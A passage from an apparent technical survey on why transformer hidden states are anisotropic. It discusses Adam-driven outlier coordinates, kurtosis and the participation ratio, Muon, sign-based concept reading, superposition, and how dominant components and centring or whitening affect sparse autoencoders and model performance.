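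Adam was the main remaining candidate cause because it scales each weight separately. On the first training step, it moves each weight by about the learning rate η in the direction that lowers the loss, however large the gradient is. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), the step has length η. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the step has length 1.41η. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, but this doesn't explain why certain coordinates grow so large.

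Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion provisional because they had not replaced Adam with another optimiser. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters trained on simple stories, and found no privileged basis when they used stochastic gradient descent instead. This is direct evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis, though it comes from a very small model.

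### Outlier coordinates and the spectrum

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, ran the same kind of test on larger models. They first computed each coordinate's root-mean-square value sⱼ over many inputs, and then a version of kurtosis across the d coordinates:

Kurt = d Σⱼ sⱼ⁴ / (Σⱼ sⱼ²)²

The outlier measure is 1 if all d coordinates are equally large and approaches d if one dominates. Lower learning rates reduced it, as did a larger ε, which weakens Adam's separate scaling of each weight's update. In an image-classification task where gradient descent and Adam learned at similar speeds, gradient descent produced weaker outliers.

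Gradient descent usually trains language models less well, so He and colleagues also tested SOAP. This optimiser runs Adam in rotated axes, which it derives from the gradients and updates during training. The table compares SOAP with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, in three variants of a language model with 125 million parameters. The values are averages over layers.

| Architecture | Kurtosis with AdamW | Kurtosis with SOAP |
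|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Transformer with gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| Outlier Protected transformer | 12.0 | 1.2 |

SOAP also improved the predictions of all three models, so the weaker outliers are not a sign of poor training.

These results bear on the uneven spectrum too. He and colleagues report that subtracting each coordinate's mean makes no qualitative difference to the kurtosis, so the outlier coordinates vary strongly as well as being large. For centred states, the squared eigenvalues of the covariance matrix add up to at least Σ sⱼ⁴, which limits the participation ratio:

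PR ≤ d / Kurt

A layer with 768 coordinates and a kurtosis of 61.4 can have a participation ratio of at most about 13. With a kurtosis of 5.1, the limit is about 150. These limits are calculated from the published averages, not measured, and a high limit doesn't guarantee a high participation ratio. But they show that the choice of optimiser can affect how many directions a state uses.

Architecture also matters. The Outlier Protected design removes the usual normalisation layers, scales down what each layer adds to the residual stream, and limits how sharp attention can become. He et al. trained a standard model and an Outlier Protected model, each with 7 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens with AdamW. The two models had similar losses, but kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model and stayed below 10 in the Outlier Protected one. Adam alone is therefore not enough to produce extreme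 outliers. He et al. suggest that they come from the combination of normalisation layers and an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately.

They also derive a relation between outlier coordinates and the narrow cone. If all states have the same length, it can be written as

average of cos² = Kurt / d + Q

where Q is the contribution from products of different coordinates. In their 1.2-billion-parameter standard model, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar states. Its kurtosis peaked above 1,000 and its average similarity above 0.8.

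The relation allows a cone without outliers. If a large offset has the same size in every coordinate, all states are nearly parallel but the kurtosis is close to 1, because the similarity appears in Q. Rotating the axes leaves the left side unchanged but can shift the balance between the two terms on the right. He and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not fully rigorous, and found that the link between similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimiser scales weights separately. This may mean that something else creates the offset and Adam concentrates it in a few coordinates.

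### Outliers under Muon and in newer designs

Muon, which companies now use to train some very large models, provides another test. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon differs from Adam by multiplying the running average M of a weight matrix's gradients by (MMᵀ)^(−1/2), which makes all of M's nonzero singular values equal to 1. If the axes rotate, the update rotates with them, so Muon should not favour particular coordinates.

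However, developers typically use Adam for the token embeddings and other parameters that Muon does not handle. A model trained with Muon could therefore have fewer outlier coordinates but still have the drift in its token vectors that Coupled Adam is meant to prevent.

Two fine-tuning studies found little benefit from Muon. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), activation kurtosis after fine-tuning was lower with Muon than with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about equal on two. In *S²D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) used Muon to fine-tune SigLIP2, a vision model pretrained with AdamW, and large outliers remained. But these studies test whether Muon removes existing outliers, not whether pretraining with Muon would prevent them.

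Chavan and colleagues also blame long training with AdamW, because outliers become more severe from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, and each model was trained more extensively than the last. In layer 9, the weight matrix's largest singular component accounts for 18%, 14% and 88% of the strongest activation in the three models, respectively. This comparison can't isolate the optimiser's effect, since the models also differ in their data and training methods. The activations also come from inside the feed-forward networks, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. This makes the coordinate axes special under any optimiser, so the result is only weak evidence about the residual stream.

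Other recent work changes the architecture or the scaling of the weights instead. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that outliers in a 24-billion-parameter model surged early in training and then faded as the learning rate fell, which fits He and colleagues' finding on learning rates. Adding a learned gate to the normalisation layers prevented the surge. The paper argues that outliers serve to rescale the other coordinates, because a normalisation layer shrinks them when one coordinate is very large. A gate can do this without an outlier.

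*μnit Scaling* (2025) presents a method for training in 8-bit arithmetic. Models trained with it, which had 1 to 13 billion parameters, showed no outliers in the inputs to their attention and feed-forward blocks, while standard models had them at every size. Large transformers can therefore work without these outliers, but the paper does not identify the mechanism, so it is unclear which of the changes removed them.

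### Frequency, curvature and gradients

Bernas and colleagues propose a different link between word frequency and anisotropy. They assume that the vectors near any given token lie close to a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the hidden state. The surface may curve, but the directions that run along it at a given point, called tangent directions, form a flat approximation of it near that point.

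In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens tended to move less between training checkpoints after the warm-up period than those of rare tokens. Each vector's average distance from its central position had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Adam's higher effective learning rates for rare tokens may contribute to this pattern.

The result was much weaker in EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, with a correlation of about −0.2 in the 210-million-parameter version and 0.1 in the 610-million-parameter version. Bernas and colleagues consider this a weaker form of the same effect, because the smallest and largest distances in the bigger model still changed slightly in the expected direction. But the bigger model's average correlation has the opposite sign, so the effect may not extend to all language models. The researchers suggest that EuroBERT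 differs because its training hides half of the tokens and balances the amount of text across languages.

The next step is a geometric argument about what happens when vectors stay close to a central position. Let r be the distance between two points along the surface and t the straight-line distance. For small r,

t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12

where κ measures how sharply the surface bends in that direction. On a circle of radius 1, κ is 1. The straight line between two points is 4% shorter than the arc if the arc has length 1, but only 0.04% shorter if the arc has length 0.1. Vectors that stay close to their central position therefore reveal little of the curvature, and their cloud looks flat.

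Flatness alone does not produce anisotropy, because a flat patch with 500 dimensions can have equal variance in all of them. The hidden states are anisotropic only if the surface has few dimensions compared with the width, which is one of the argument's assumptions, or if something makes the variance unequal across the tangent directions.

Bernas and colleagues argue that training itself strengthens the tangent directions. They estimated these directions from the models' activations during training and compared them with the gradients. These directions carried unusually high gradient energy (the squared length of the gradient along them) and accounted for more of the gradients' anisotropy than the same number of control directions.

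Some of this alignment would occur even if the gradients did not cause the anisotropy. The gradient of a linear layer's weights is a sum of products between error signals and the layer's inputs, so it is largest in directions where the inputs are already large. Concentrated gradients could therefore be a result of anisotropic states as well as a cause. To separate the two, researchers would have to weaken the gradient along the tangent directions during training and see whether the states spread out.

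### Which explanation accounts for which feature?

The explanations compete less than they seem to, because they account for different features and rest on evidence of different strength.

| Explanation | Strongest kind of evidence | Feature it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-token gradients scaled by Adam | Intervention on the optimiser | Mean of the token vectors |
| Adam's separate scaling of weights | Interventions on the optimiser and the axes | Outlier coordinates, and through them part of the uneven spectrum |
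| Normalisation layers | Intervention on the architecture | Outlier coordinates |
| Attention sharpening | Comparison of architectures, correlations during training | Mean vector of the hidden states |
| Tangent directions | Correlation with gradients | Uneven spectrum |

The evidence is strongest for outlier coordinates. Changing any one of the optimiser, the axes or the normalisation can remove most of them, so they are not inevitable in transformers. Coupled Adam removes most of the offset in the token vectors, so most of that offset is avoidable too.

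The mean vector of the hidden states is harder to explain. Attention is a plausible cause, but some attention-based image models have little or no cone. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* found that states stayed nearly at right angles to each other under every optimiser tested, which suggests that Adam does not always produce a cone.

Results from the hybrid model Jamba2 suggest that attention is a cause of the uneven spectrum, but its effect can't be separated from that of the rest of the block. The hardest result to explain is the collapse in effective rank that Roger and colleagues found in a network learning to forecast time series. Neither a shared offset nor rare words can explain it, but outlier coordinates or the simplicity of the data could.

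Training the same network from the same initial weights with Adam and with SOAP would help separate these two causes. If the effective rank collapsed only with Adam, the optimiser would be the main cause. If it collapsed with both, the effective rank of the correlation matrix would show whether a few large coordinates were responsible.

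## What correlation structure means for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. The simplest method would be to read the hidden state one coordinate at a time. Low correlation between coordinates means that none repeats another, but it doesn't guarantee that each has a clear meaning, because two uncorrelated coordinates can each respond to many unrelated properties of the input.

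Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that coordinates inside a feed-forward network are more likely to be individually meaningful because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. In the residual stream, only training can give individual coordinates a special meaning.

### Reading concepts from signs

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) argue for reading the residual stream directly. They passed every token in the vocabulary through four language models, one token at a time after a start marker, and kept only the sign of each coordinate. They also chose 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, and collected 50 example tokens, called anchors, for each.

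Let p be the share of a concept's anchors for which a coordinate is positive, and q the share among all other tokens. The coordinate's score for that concept is

score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

A useless coordinate scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal words and 35% of other tokens scores 0.775. The concept is the set of coordinates that score at least 0.75, each with the sign it usually takes for the anchors. To check whether a token belongs to the concept, one counts how many of these coordinates have the expected sign.

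| Model | Best single coordinate | Random-anchor baseline | Whole concept (AUC) | Top-5 accuracy from signs alone | Mean information between two signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.877 | 0.631 | 0.9989 | 67% | 0.0003 bits |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.874 | 0.646 | 0.9997 | 80% | 0.0008 bits |
| Mistral 7B | 0.854 | 0.651 | 0.9983 | 93.5% | 0.0012 bits |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.871 | 0.648 | 0.9992 | 55.5% | 0.0036 bits |

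AUC is the probability that a random token from the concept gets a higher count than a random token from outside it. The baseline is needed because the best of several thousand coordinates will have an AUC above 0.5 by luck. To set it, Nalagatla and colleagues drew 100 random sets of 50 tokens and took the AUC that only 5% of the sets exceeded. The concepts' AUCs appear to use the same anchors that defined the concepts, but Gemma's average was still 0.990 on anchors held out for testing. In running text, the average was between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the model.

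The sign-only test replaced every value in the final hidden state with +1 or −1 and passed the result through the output layer. The full model's top-ranked next token stayed in the top five for 56% to 94% of 200 prompts. When the signs were shuffled among the coordinates, that token was never in the top five.

In the same concept search on untrained copies of three of the models, the best coordinate scored only 0.60 to 0.68, about the level of random anchors. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 in this comparison, somewhat lower than in the table. In the untrained copies, 11 concepts had a coordinate above the threshold in Mistral, and none did in Qwen or Gemma. Training therefore creates the link between signs and concepts.

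The last column gives the mutual information between the signs of two coordinates, averaged over 1,000 random pairs. If one sign determined the other, the mutual information could be as high as 1 bit. Nalagatla and colleagues report values below 0.006 bits, which is true of all the averages, but one pair reached 0.073 bits. They conclude that coordinates share almost no information and can be read one at a time.

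### Why the coordinates still work as a group

Small values of mutual information can correspond to much larger correlations. If two coordinates are normally distributed with mean zero and Pearson correlation r, their signs have a correlation of c = (2/π) arcsin r and mutual information of about c²/(2 ln 2) bits. A value of 0.006 bits then corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.14, and the average of 0.0008 bits for Qwen 3.5-4B corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.05. Across 2,560 coordinates, correlations of that size would lower the participation ratio of the standardised state to about 320, or 12% of the width. If the signs are measured relative to zero, the true correlations could be higher, because a coordinate with a large mean rarely changes sign, so its sign carries little information about any other.

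Low pairwise information doesn't rule out joint structure either, and the concepts in the study are joint structures. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of tokens and makes 40 coordinates positive, and the signs of those coordinates are random in all other tokens. Any two of these coordinates have a correlation of about 0.01 and share less than 0.0001 bits of information. But all 40 would be positive by chance only about once in a trillion tokens, so together they identify the concept almost perfectly.

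A single coordinate does far worse. The best one for a typical concept in Qwen 3.5-4B scores 0.874. If it is equally accurate for tokens inside and outside the concept, it correctly flags about 44 of the 50 anchors but also wrongly flags about 31,000 of the model's 248,000 tokens.

The interventions support the same conclusion. Nalagatla and colleagues flipped the signs of a concept's coordinates while the model was running, and had to flip 200 to 500 of them before the scores of the concept's words fell sharply. Flipping the coordinates of a different concept, excluding any shared ones, had little effect. They describe the group of coordinates, rather than any single one, as the unit that produces the effect.

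They also compared logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of coordinates, with a small neural network that can combine them in more complicated ways. The neural network was no better on average, so a weighted sum seems to be enough for detecting concepts. A weighted sum over many coordinates measures how far the state extends along a direction, so the result supports reading concepts from directions, which need not line up with the coordinate axes.

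The sign-only test doesn't show that the model's own axes are special. If the coordinates are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the vector of signs has a cosine of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 with the original state for any choice of axes, so the output layer receives a vector that points roughly the same way. Shuffling the signs would also ruin the predictions in any axes, because it breaks the match between the state and the output weights. A better control would apply the same random rotation to the states and the output weights before taking signs.

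The study shows that signs retain a lot of information and that researchers can find concepts in them without training another model. Nalagatla and colleagues claim functional rather than statistical independence, but their evidence does not show that each coordinate has its own meaning.

### Superposition

The main argument against interpreting single coordinates is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has coordinates by giving the features overlapping directions. The features then interfere with one another, but this causes few errors if they are sparse (each is rarely active).

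For example, suppose a hidden state with two coordinates represents three features. Each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, and when active it adds a vector of length 1 to the state. The three vectors point 120 degrees apart.

| Active features | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 |
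| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

The two coordinates are uncorrelated because the contributions of B and C to their covariance cancel. They have equal variance because each coordinate's squared entries for the three single features add up to 1.5. The state is therefore isotropic around its mean, with a participation ratio of 2. But the first coordinate responds to all three features, and a value of −0.5 there could come from either B or C. The second coordinate doesn't respond to A.

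Reading along the features' own directions works much better. The projection onto A's direction is 1 when only A is active and −0.5 when only B or only C is active. When any feature is active, it is the only one about 95% of the time, and the largest projection then identifies it correctly. The method fails for combinations of features. When all three are active, the state is the same as when none are.

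No rotation can align two perpendicular axes with three feature directions. PCA can't separate the features because every direction has the same variance, and whitening changes only the overall scale. Coordinates can therefore be weakly correlated and isotropic while still mixing features.

Nalagatla and colleagues argue that real transformers probably don't face enough pressure to rely on this kind of packing. They replicated a toy network from Elhage and colleagues (2022) that has to represent many sparse features with a few coordinates. With five coordinates, it represented 16 or 17 features, and the signs of two coordinates had 0.043 to 0.071 bits of mutual information on average, far more than in real models.

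With 20 coordinates, the toy network still represented 41 to 46 features, about two per coordinate, but the average pairwise information fell to about 0.006 bits, close to the highest average in the real models. Pairwise information can therefore be very low even when features outnumber coordinates. A state with thousands of coordinates has more room for features that overlap only slightly, so low pairwise information is weak evidence against superposition.

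The toy network also shows that sign patterns and superposition can coexist. Counting matching signs recovered 88% to 100% of the represented features, the same share as projecting onto each feature's direction.

### Concept directions and the mean vector

If features lie along directions, anisotropy can distort the results of methods for finding them. One common method averages the hidden states of many examples of a concept. Without centring, this average includes the overall mean vector.

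In Wang's single-layer network, the mean vector has length 107. Suppose the averages for two unrelated concepts differ from it by vectors of length 30 that are perpendicular to it and to each other. The cosine between the two averages is then 107²/(107² + 30²) ≈ 0.93. A probe or a steering vector (a direction that researchers add to a state to change a model's behaviour) built from either average would consist mostly of the mean vector.

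Subtracting the average state of a comparison group removes the offset only if the states being studied have the same offset. Nalagatla and colleagues computed a Gemma layer's mean both from isolated tokens and from running text. For states in running text, switching between these means flipped the sign of 48.5% of coordinates after subtraction. A mean from unrelated text worked almost as well as one from similar text. "Centred" is therefore ambiguous unless a study specifies which kind of input the mean came from.

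### Principal components and sparse autoencoders

Centring leaves the uneven spectrum in place. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values at a few coordinates and token positions, which help create attention sinks.

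In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position lowered the dominant component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so the first token is not always the cause. But in other tests on Qwen models, removing the 0.8% of states with extreme lengths almost eliminated the distortion that the dominant component causes. Such states may also explain the two components that held 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B.

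The distortion matters most for sparse autoencoders, which fit a dictionary of directions to a network's hidden states. A sparse autoencoder approximates each state x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

where b is an offset, the dᵢ are the dictionary's directions, and only a few of the coefficients zᵢ are nonzero. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest positive coefficients. Other designs add a penalty on the sum of the coefficients.

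Researchers often judge a dictionary by the share of variance it fails to explain. If w is the first component's share of the variance, this error splits into

total error = w × (error along the first component) + (1 − w) × (error elsewhere)

When w is close to 1, a dictionary can miss much of the remaining structure and still score almost as well. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. For DINOv2, a vision model, the total error was 1.3% and the error outside the first component was 34%.

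The dominant component also makes the dictionary unstable. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they deleted each one, then looked for matching features in a second autoencoder that started from different random weights. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

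A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct the same large signal from many combinations of features. Suppose a state extends 10 units along the first component. One feature in that direction with a coefficient of 10 reproduces it. Two features tilted 60 degrees from that direction, on opposite sides, also reproduce it if each has a coefficient of 10, because their sideways parts cancel. Deleting either one leaves a sideways error of 8.7 units, so both look very important. Another training run may produce a different pair.

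A penalty on the sum of the coefficients favours the single feature, because the tilted pair's coefficients add up to 20. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that had a match in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while reconstruction accuracy hardly changed.

With the first component removed before training and added back to the autoencoder's output, at least 73% of the top features had a match in every model with the problem. The error outside the first component fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by up to 5% in the other models. The first component, which held most of the variance, had therefore made the dictionary harder to learn.

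The first component also contained little that was useful for classification. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 autoencoder features to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when the features came from autoencoders trained without the first component. This fits Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's probe results for Mamba and Pythia. The component is still important to the network, so the method has to put it back.

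The benefits for interpretation are less consistent. When a language model's descriptions of the top features were used to predict when those features would be active, the AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.73 for Pythia-1.4B but fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In a test of whether five features could switch a model's choice between "is" and "are", the success rate rose from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B but only to 2% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

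### Correlated features are a separate problem

Features can be correlated even if the coordinates are not, and this can also distort what a sparse autoencoder learns. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few entries tends to merge correlated features.

Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, A is active alone in 30% of inputs and together with B in 10%, and the dictionary has room for only one direction. A direction along A leaves an average squared error of 0.10, all from the missing B. Tilting it towards B, to 0.96A + 0.29B, lowers the error to 0.07. Training to minimise the error therefore produces a mixture, even though a pure direction for A would be easier to interpret.

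In toy experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the features are related. With independent features, the single dictionary entry learned A alone, but B leaked into the offset b. When B was active only alongside A, the entry also included a positive amount of B, and when the two tended not to occur together, it included a negative amount. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent either kind of mixing, but it did help when B was merely more likely to occur with A.

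They tested for the same effect in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b by adding 64 entries to a trained dictionary and continuing to train it. If an old entry contains part of a feature that a new entry now represents, the old entry should move along the new entry's direction. The old entries moved along these directions more than along random ones. The effect was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer entries, but it also appeared in those with 65,536.

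Decorrelating the coordinates can't solve this problem, because the dictionary would still have fewer entries than there are features.

### What centring, rescaling and whitening gain and lose

Centring mainly prevents the offset from disabling parts of a dictionary. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied why some dictionary entries, known as dead features, never become active. Before training, an entry with weights w responds to a state x by

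w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. If it is strongly negative, the entry can never become active, and it then receives no gradient to correct it. Let γ be the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the expected share of entries that start out with permanently negative responses is

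Φ(−4.26 / γ)

for a test on 100,000 states. This is almost zero at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15. In a TopK autoencoder, many more entries are dead because they never rank among the k largest. Wang's network has a γ of only about 1.4, so even a mean vector that makes up most of each state need not cause much trouble.

Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of entries that were dead for this reason, and 0.89 with the share that failed to reach the top k. Centring lowered the initial share of dead features from 98% to less than 5% for AlphaFold3, a model of molecular structure, but made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia. For the protein model ESM3, a centred dictionary with 2,048 entries captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred dictionary with 8,192 entries.

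Centring loses no information, since the mean can be added back exactly. But the result depends on the inputs used to compute the mean, and the variance remains uneven. After Simon and colleagues centred the states of Evo1, a genomic model, 73% of features were still dead at the start. Four of the states' 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance.

Rescaling can apply to coordinates or to whole states. Standardising every coordinate, as Timkey and van Schijndel proposed, keeps outlier coordinates from dominating, but it magnifies coordinates that barely vary. Even then, a few directions can still hold most of the variance.

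Rescaling each state to a standard length limits the influence of extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan measured the error of OpenAI's public GPT-2 autoencoders, which centre and normalise each state. The error outside the first component was 10.9 times the total error on the original scale, but 1.03 times on the normalised scale. Rescaling discards the state's length unless it is stored separately. Simon and colleagues found that this kind of rescaling reduced dead features in ESM3 to about 20%, but the dictionary captured fewer biological concepts.

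Whitening is the most thorough option, since it makes the centred states fully isotropic. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested it on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B by training matched pairs of autoencoders, with and without whitening, on 500 million tokens. The pairs covered two dictionary sizes, several levels of sparsity, and both sparsity-penalty and TopK autoencoders.

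| Measure (higher is better) | With penalty: standard → whitened | TopK: standard → whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe on one feature | 0.757 → 0.812 | 0.754 → 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.176 → 0.271 | 0.311 → 0.304 |
| Removing one class without harming others | 0.021 → 0.098 | 0.141 → 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 → 0.772 | 0.837 → 0.794 |
| Preserving the model's predictions | 0.980 → 0.954 | 0.990 → 0.968 |

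The gain in probe accuracy is convincing because it appears in both designs. The other two gains are significant only for the design with a penalty, where whitening mostly compensates for a weak baseline. Sarawatula and Klindt report an improvement of 372% for removing one class, but the whitened result of 0.098 is still below the 0.141 that TopK achieves without whitening. For someone already using TopK, whitening therefore improves only the probes and makes reconstruction less accurate.

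Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that accuracy falls because whitening gives noisy directions as much weight as informative ones. In Wang's network, whitening would magnify the smallest 397 components about 30 times relative to the largest one. However, Sarawatula and Klindt undid the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so high-variance directions still counted most in the training loss. Noise can therefore explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

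Removing a single dominant direction may avoid much of this harm. Delisle and Tan compared the two methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and found that whitening lowered the error outside the first component by 39%, while removing that component lowered it by 38%. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value, and removing the component reduced it.

Full whitening is most justified when almost all directions have very little variance. Whitening eliminated the remaining dead features in Evo1 and in every other layer where centring had not been enough. Simon and colleagues recommend centring by default, and whitening only if the effective rank, after rescaling each state, is below about 2% of the width.

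## Whether a more isotropic model is a better model

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy matters for performance. Some see it as a defect that wastes capacity, others see it as a side effect of training choices, and some argue that it helps classification. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks they study and in how the next stage of computation uses the hidden states.

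### Word vectors without their top components

The idea that anisotropy is a defect goes back to methods that give each word one fixed vector. Researchers judged the similarity of two words by the cosine between their vectors. Mu and Viswanath observed in *All-but-the-Top* (2017) that these vectors share a large mean and that a few principal components dominate what remains. As *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains, the top components seemed to reflect how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning. The remedy was to subtract the mean vector μ and then remove the top components u₁, …, u_D from each word vector v:

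v_new = (v − μ) − Σᵢ (uᵢ · (v − μ)) uᵢ

Suppose two synonyms have the same meaning component, of length 1, but one word is common and the other rare, so they lie at +2 and −2 along a perpendicular frequency direction. Their cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. Two unrelated common words, both at +2 and with perpendicular meaning components of length 1, have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8. Removing the frequency direction changes the cosines to 1 and 0.

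The procedure improved results on word similarity, sentence similarity and word analogies, as Mickus and Attieh (2024) note in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*. Cosine similarity has no adjustable weights, so it can't learn to ignore the frequency direction, but a language model's output layer is trained together with the hidden states and can ignore directions that don't help. The gains on word similarity therefore don't show that anisotropy worsens a language model's predictions.

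### Effective rank and loss in 108 small language models

The best evidence that uneven geometry is a side effect comes from *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models in the style of OLMo, an open family of language models. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and 64 to 768 coordinates per hidden state. The researchers trained them on 8 to 128 billion tokens and varied the batch size, learning rate and weight decay.

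The main measure is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix as a share of its maximum. It describes the output weights rather than the hidden states, which can behave differently. The appendix reports the effective rank of the last token's final-layer states, which varied much less between models.

The table gives Spearman correlations with the loss, which compare the models' rankings on each quantity. A negative value means models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss.

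| Factors taken into account | Output matrix | Final hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | +0.77 |
| Size and tokens, by linear regression | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Size and tokens, by a scaling law | −0.72 | +0.73 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Before any correction, models with a higher effective rank in the output matrix tend to perform better, while those with a higher effective rank in the hidden states tend to perform worse. Correcting for model size and token count with linear regression removes most of the first correlation and all of the second. Correcting with a scaling law, which predicts the loss from the same two factors, hardly changes either, so the result depends on the method of correction. After controlling for all training settings, both correlations are weak and not statistically significant. However, another table in the appendix gives a correlation of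 −0.26 for the output matrix in what seems to be the same analysis, so a modest association may remain. In tests on held-out models, adding either effective rank to size, compute and token count barely improved predictions of the loss.

Some individual models also don't fit the pattern. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Many of the models with a high rank and poor predictions were trained on few tokens in large batches. With 2,048 tokens per sequence, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 122,000 updates in batches of 32 sequences but only about 7,600 in batches of 512. After so few updates, the output matrix may still resemble its random starting values, which have a high effective rank.

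Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, but the loss fell and then rose. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, although the smallest models predicted best with weak decay. Runs with more training tokens had a higher rank and a lower loss, which could explain much of the overall correlation between rank and loss. But those runs also used larger batches, so their higher rank may come from the batch size.

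Sharing one matrix between input and output raised the effective rank at all three model sizes compared. The loss fell slightly in the 75-million-parameter model and rose slightly in the two smaller ones. The increase in effective rank also counts against the suggestion that separate matrices make the large Pythia models isotropic.

A low rank did seem harmful after quantisation, which stores the trained weights with fewer bits to save memory. In the 4-million-parameter models, the loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as the rank fell. Some models with weak weight decay and a very low rank predicted well before quantisation but badly after it. The pattern was less clear at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million. Across all sizes, a correlation of −0.21 remained after controlling for the training settings. This is the study's best evidence that a low rank is a defect,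 though it mainly concerns extreme cases in very small models.

Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined saturation, in which a small model's predictions get worse late in training. Researchers had previously attributed this to a low-rank output matrix, based mainly on evidence from Pythia models. In Pythia-14M, the loss rises near the end of training as the effective rank drops sharply. They trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that its attention and feed-forward blocks ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither the loss nor the rank deteriorated. A version trained on fewer tokens with smaller batches had a much lower rank, but its loss didn't rise either.

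A low rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation. The study also says that a low rank isn't necessary, but none of these models saturated while keeping a high rank. A sudden drop in rank, as in Pythia-14M, might have different effects from the gradual decline in the OLMo model.

In the Coupled Adam experiments, making token vectors more isotropic barely changed the loss of the larger models when model size and training length stayed fixed. This also suggests that isotropy is a side effect and not a cause of better performance.

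### Studies in which isotropy predicts performance

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, report that perplexity is closely linked to dispersion, which they define as one minus the average cosine similarity of final-layer states. They ran 100,000 pieces of text through each model and grouped them by perplexity. The groups that a model predicted better had more dispersed states. This link appeared in Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models and emerged mainly through training.

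This comparison holds model size and training length constant because it compares texts within one model, so it doesn't show that a model with more dispersed states predicts better than another model. Li and colleagues also did not subtract the mean, so dispersion largely reflects how strong the shared offset is within each group. If the mean vector works as a default guess, as it seems to in Wang's single-layer network, states for hard texts may stay closer to it.

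Their other comparisons do involve different models, but have weaker controls. Across 30 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, correlations between dispersion and performance were above 0.9, but almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with performance. A related measure, based on the output vectors of digits and ordinary words, ranked nine Qwen models in exact order of their accuracy in mathematics, though these models differed in both size and fine-tuning. Rewarding dispersion during training lowered perplexity slightly, but only in models trained for at most 1,000 steps.

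*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 image classifiers trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. The participation ratio of the centred final-layer states correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of parameters. The analysis did not control for training length or method, which also vary among these classifiers.

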